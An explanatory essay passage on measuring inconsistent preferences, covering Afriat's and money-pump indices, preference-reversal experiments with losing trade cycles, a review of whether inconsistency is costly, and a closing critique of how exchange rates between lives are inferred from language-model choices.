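An older index, Afriat's, measures how much waste we must allow for before the contradiction disappears. Suppose a shopper spends the same amount on two days, and could have bought the other day's bundle for 1% less on the first day and 11% less on the second. Allowing for just over 1% waste removes the contradiction, so Afriat's index is 1%, while the money pump index is 6%, the average of 1% and 11%. For pairs of periods in the supermarket data, the median was 2.4% on Afriat's index and 6% on the money pump index. By both measures, most households' contradictions would have cost them little.

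### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

A purchase record is only indirect evidence of what someone would do if a trader offered them swaps. A few experimenters have put people through losing cycles, using a pattern called preference reversal. In 1971 the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people these two bets.

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
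|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 35 in 36 | $4 | $1 | $3.86 |
| Riskier bet | 11 in 36 | $16 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In *How Bad Is Incoherence*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig explain how someone could exploit this. Suppose a woman would rather have the safer bet, but prices it at $3 and the riskier one at $5. A trader sells her the riskier bet for $5, swaps it for the safer one, and then buys the safer one back for $3. She again has no bets, but has $2 less than she started with.

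This argument assumes that she would buy the riskier bet for $5, but $5 is the lowest price at which she would sell it, and she might not pay that much. Owners in the mug experiments often asked for about twice what buyers offered. If she would pay only $2.50 for the riskier bet, she would refuse the first trade and lose nothing. To show that she is a money pump, the trader has to know the price at which she would buy the bet.

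In Chu and Chu's *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (1990), the experimenters made subjects carry out the losing trades when their choices and prices conflicted. The experiment therefore shows what people do after losing money because of their stated prices, but not that they would have accepted every trade if they had been free to refuse.

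The subjects quickly learned to avoid reversals. In groups limited to two losing cycles, reversals fell from 39 to 5. In a group with no limit, they fell from 55 to 1 after three cycles. Subjects who had lost money on one set of bets also avoided reversals on new ones, so they had learned more than the right answers to particular questions.

Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (*Rationality spillovers*, 2001) studied how far this learning would spread. At first, a third of their subjects' answers were reversals. The rate halved after three rounds of losing trades and was below 5% after nine. The subjects also became more consistent about hypothetical lotteries over experiences in nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear, where no trader could take their money. They did this mainly by lowering their prices for the riskier bets.

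*Preference reversal and arbitrage* (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985) reported less dramatic results from trades that lost subjects money. Reversals were already uncommon and did not become rarer. But the average cost per reversal fell by 39%, so subjects' prices had moved closer to matching their choices.

Losing money also makes a subject slightly poorer, which could change how much they would pay for a bet. A later experiment by Cherry and Shogren helps to separate learning from wealth. Of the 54 subjects who traded for real, all but two had stopped reversing after three rounds. Other subjects heard about money pumps only through hypothetical examples and lost nothing, yet their reversals also declined, so the effect does not require a change in wealth. With stakes of a few dollars, the change in wealth is also probably too small to have caused the large changes in the other experiments.

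### Markets where nobody punishes the mistake

A mistake is unusually easy to learn from when it causes a sudden loss within a few minutes. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) points out that consumers rarely meet such losses outside confidence tricks. People may protect themselves from these tricks by ignoring strangers who come to the door, without having consistent preferences.

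People learn less from ordinary markets. As with the randomly drawn prices for mugs, a seller who asks too much misses a sale she would have liked only if the market price falls between her true value and the price she named. She may then ask for less next time. At any other market price, she gets no sign that she asked too much. Loomes and colleagues therefore expect repeated markets to correct mistakes that make people miss good trades, but to leave many others uncorrected.

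Their experiment used repeated markets without losing cycles. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank as subjects gained experience, but preference reversals did not become rarer. The cycles in the earlier experiments may therefore have removed a pattern that would survive in most markets.

*The preference reversal phenomenon*, by Cox and Grether, seems to point the other way. Subjects priced the bets in auctions, and after five rounds their prices mostly agreed with their choices. But the way the auctions worked may have pushed the prices down. One of the lowest offers to sell set the market price, so most subjects saw a price below their own. If they took it as a hint about the bet's value, they would ask for less in the next round. The effect should be strongest for the riskier bet, whose value is harder to judge, and lowering that bet's price removes a reversal. Loomes and colleagues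 note that asking prices in these auctions did follow earlier market prices.

Many reversals may also be random errors. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, reanalysed earlier experiments and found that when the payment scheme rewarded honest answers, a model with stable preferences and random errors fitted the data as well as any model could. Someone who makes random errors can still lose money on a particular round, but a trader who repeated the cycle could not count on the same errors.

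### Whether inconsistency is costly

Arkes and colleagues searched for evidence that people lose money because their preferences are inconsistent. They found 107 articles on money pumps and circular preferences, but none showed a person repeatedly losing money because of circular choices among three or more options. They also found 1,036 articles on preference reversals and the principle that equivalent ways of asking should give the same ranking. Only four of these, the experiments with losing trades described above, had tested whether people lose anything because of reversals.

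They conclude that there is little evidence that inconsistency is costly, or that people fail to learn when it is. The conclusion about learning has better support than the one about cost. In all four experiments, people reduced their reversals or the cost of them, but the other thousand or so articles included no test for a cost. How quickly people learned also depended on someone showing them the loss. Nobody tells a household that it could have bought the same groceries for less, so it may go on overspending for years.

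The review also argues that consistency is the wrong standard for judging most decisions. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1% chance that it does, has consistent probabilities but a disastrous belief. Arkes and colleagues cite an estimate that a similar belief within the South African government led to 330,000 deaths by delaying treatment. Someone who was nearly certain that HIV causes AIDS, but whose probabilities added up to slightly more than 100%, would have made much better decisions. Similarly, a shopper with slightly inconsistent exchange rates may do far better than one whose rates are consistent but lead her to buy things she has no use for.

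### Exchange rates inferred from language models

The quantities matter as much when researchers infer exchange rates from the choices of language models. Mazeika and colleagues used curves of the form *a* ln N + *b*, where N is the number of lives, to calculate that GPT-4o values ten lives in the United States as much as one in Japan. This ratio stays the same for larger numbers only if *a* is the same for both countries. If *a* is a quarter larger for Japan, a hundred Japanese lives match about 3,200 American ones, or 32 to one. If it is a quarter smaller, they match about 320, or three to one. These ratios also differ from marginal rates. If the utilities of lives saved in the two countries add up, and *a* is the same for both, a model that had already saved equal numbers in each would value one more life in either country equally, because the constant *b*, which produces the ten-to-one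 ratio, has no effect on the marginal rate.

A difference between the rates for two countries shows a preference, which may be objectionable for other reasons, but not an inconsistency. Rates from one set of fitted curves always agree with each other if the quantities match, as they do for any utility function, so the fitting has removed any contradictions in the answers. To find them, a researcher has to check the original choices for circular preferences, which were rare in the largest models. Asking a model to price the outcomes it chose between would also help, since many of the people who preferred the safer bet revealed a conflict only when they named their prices.
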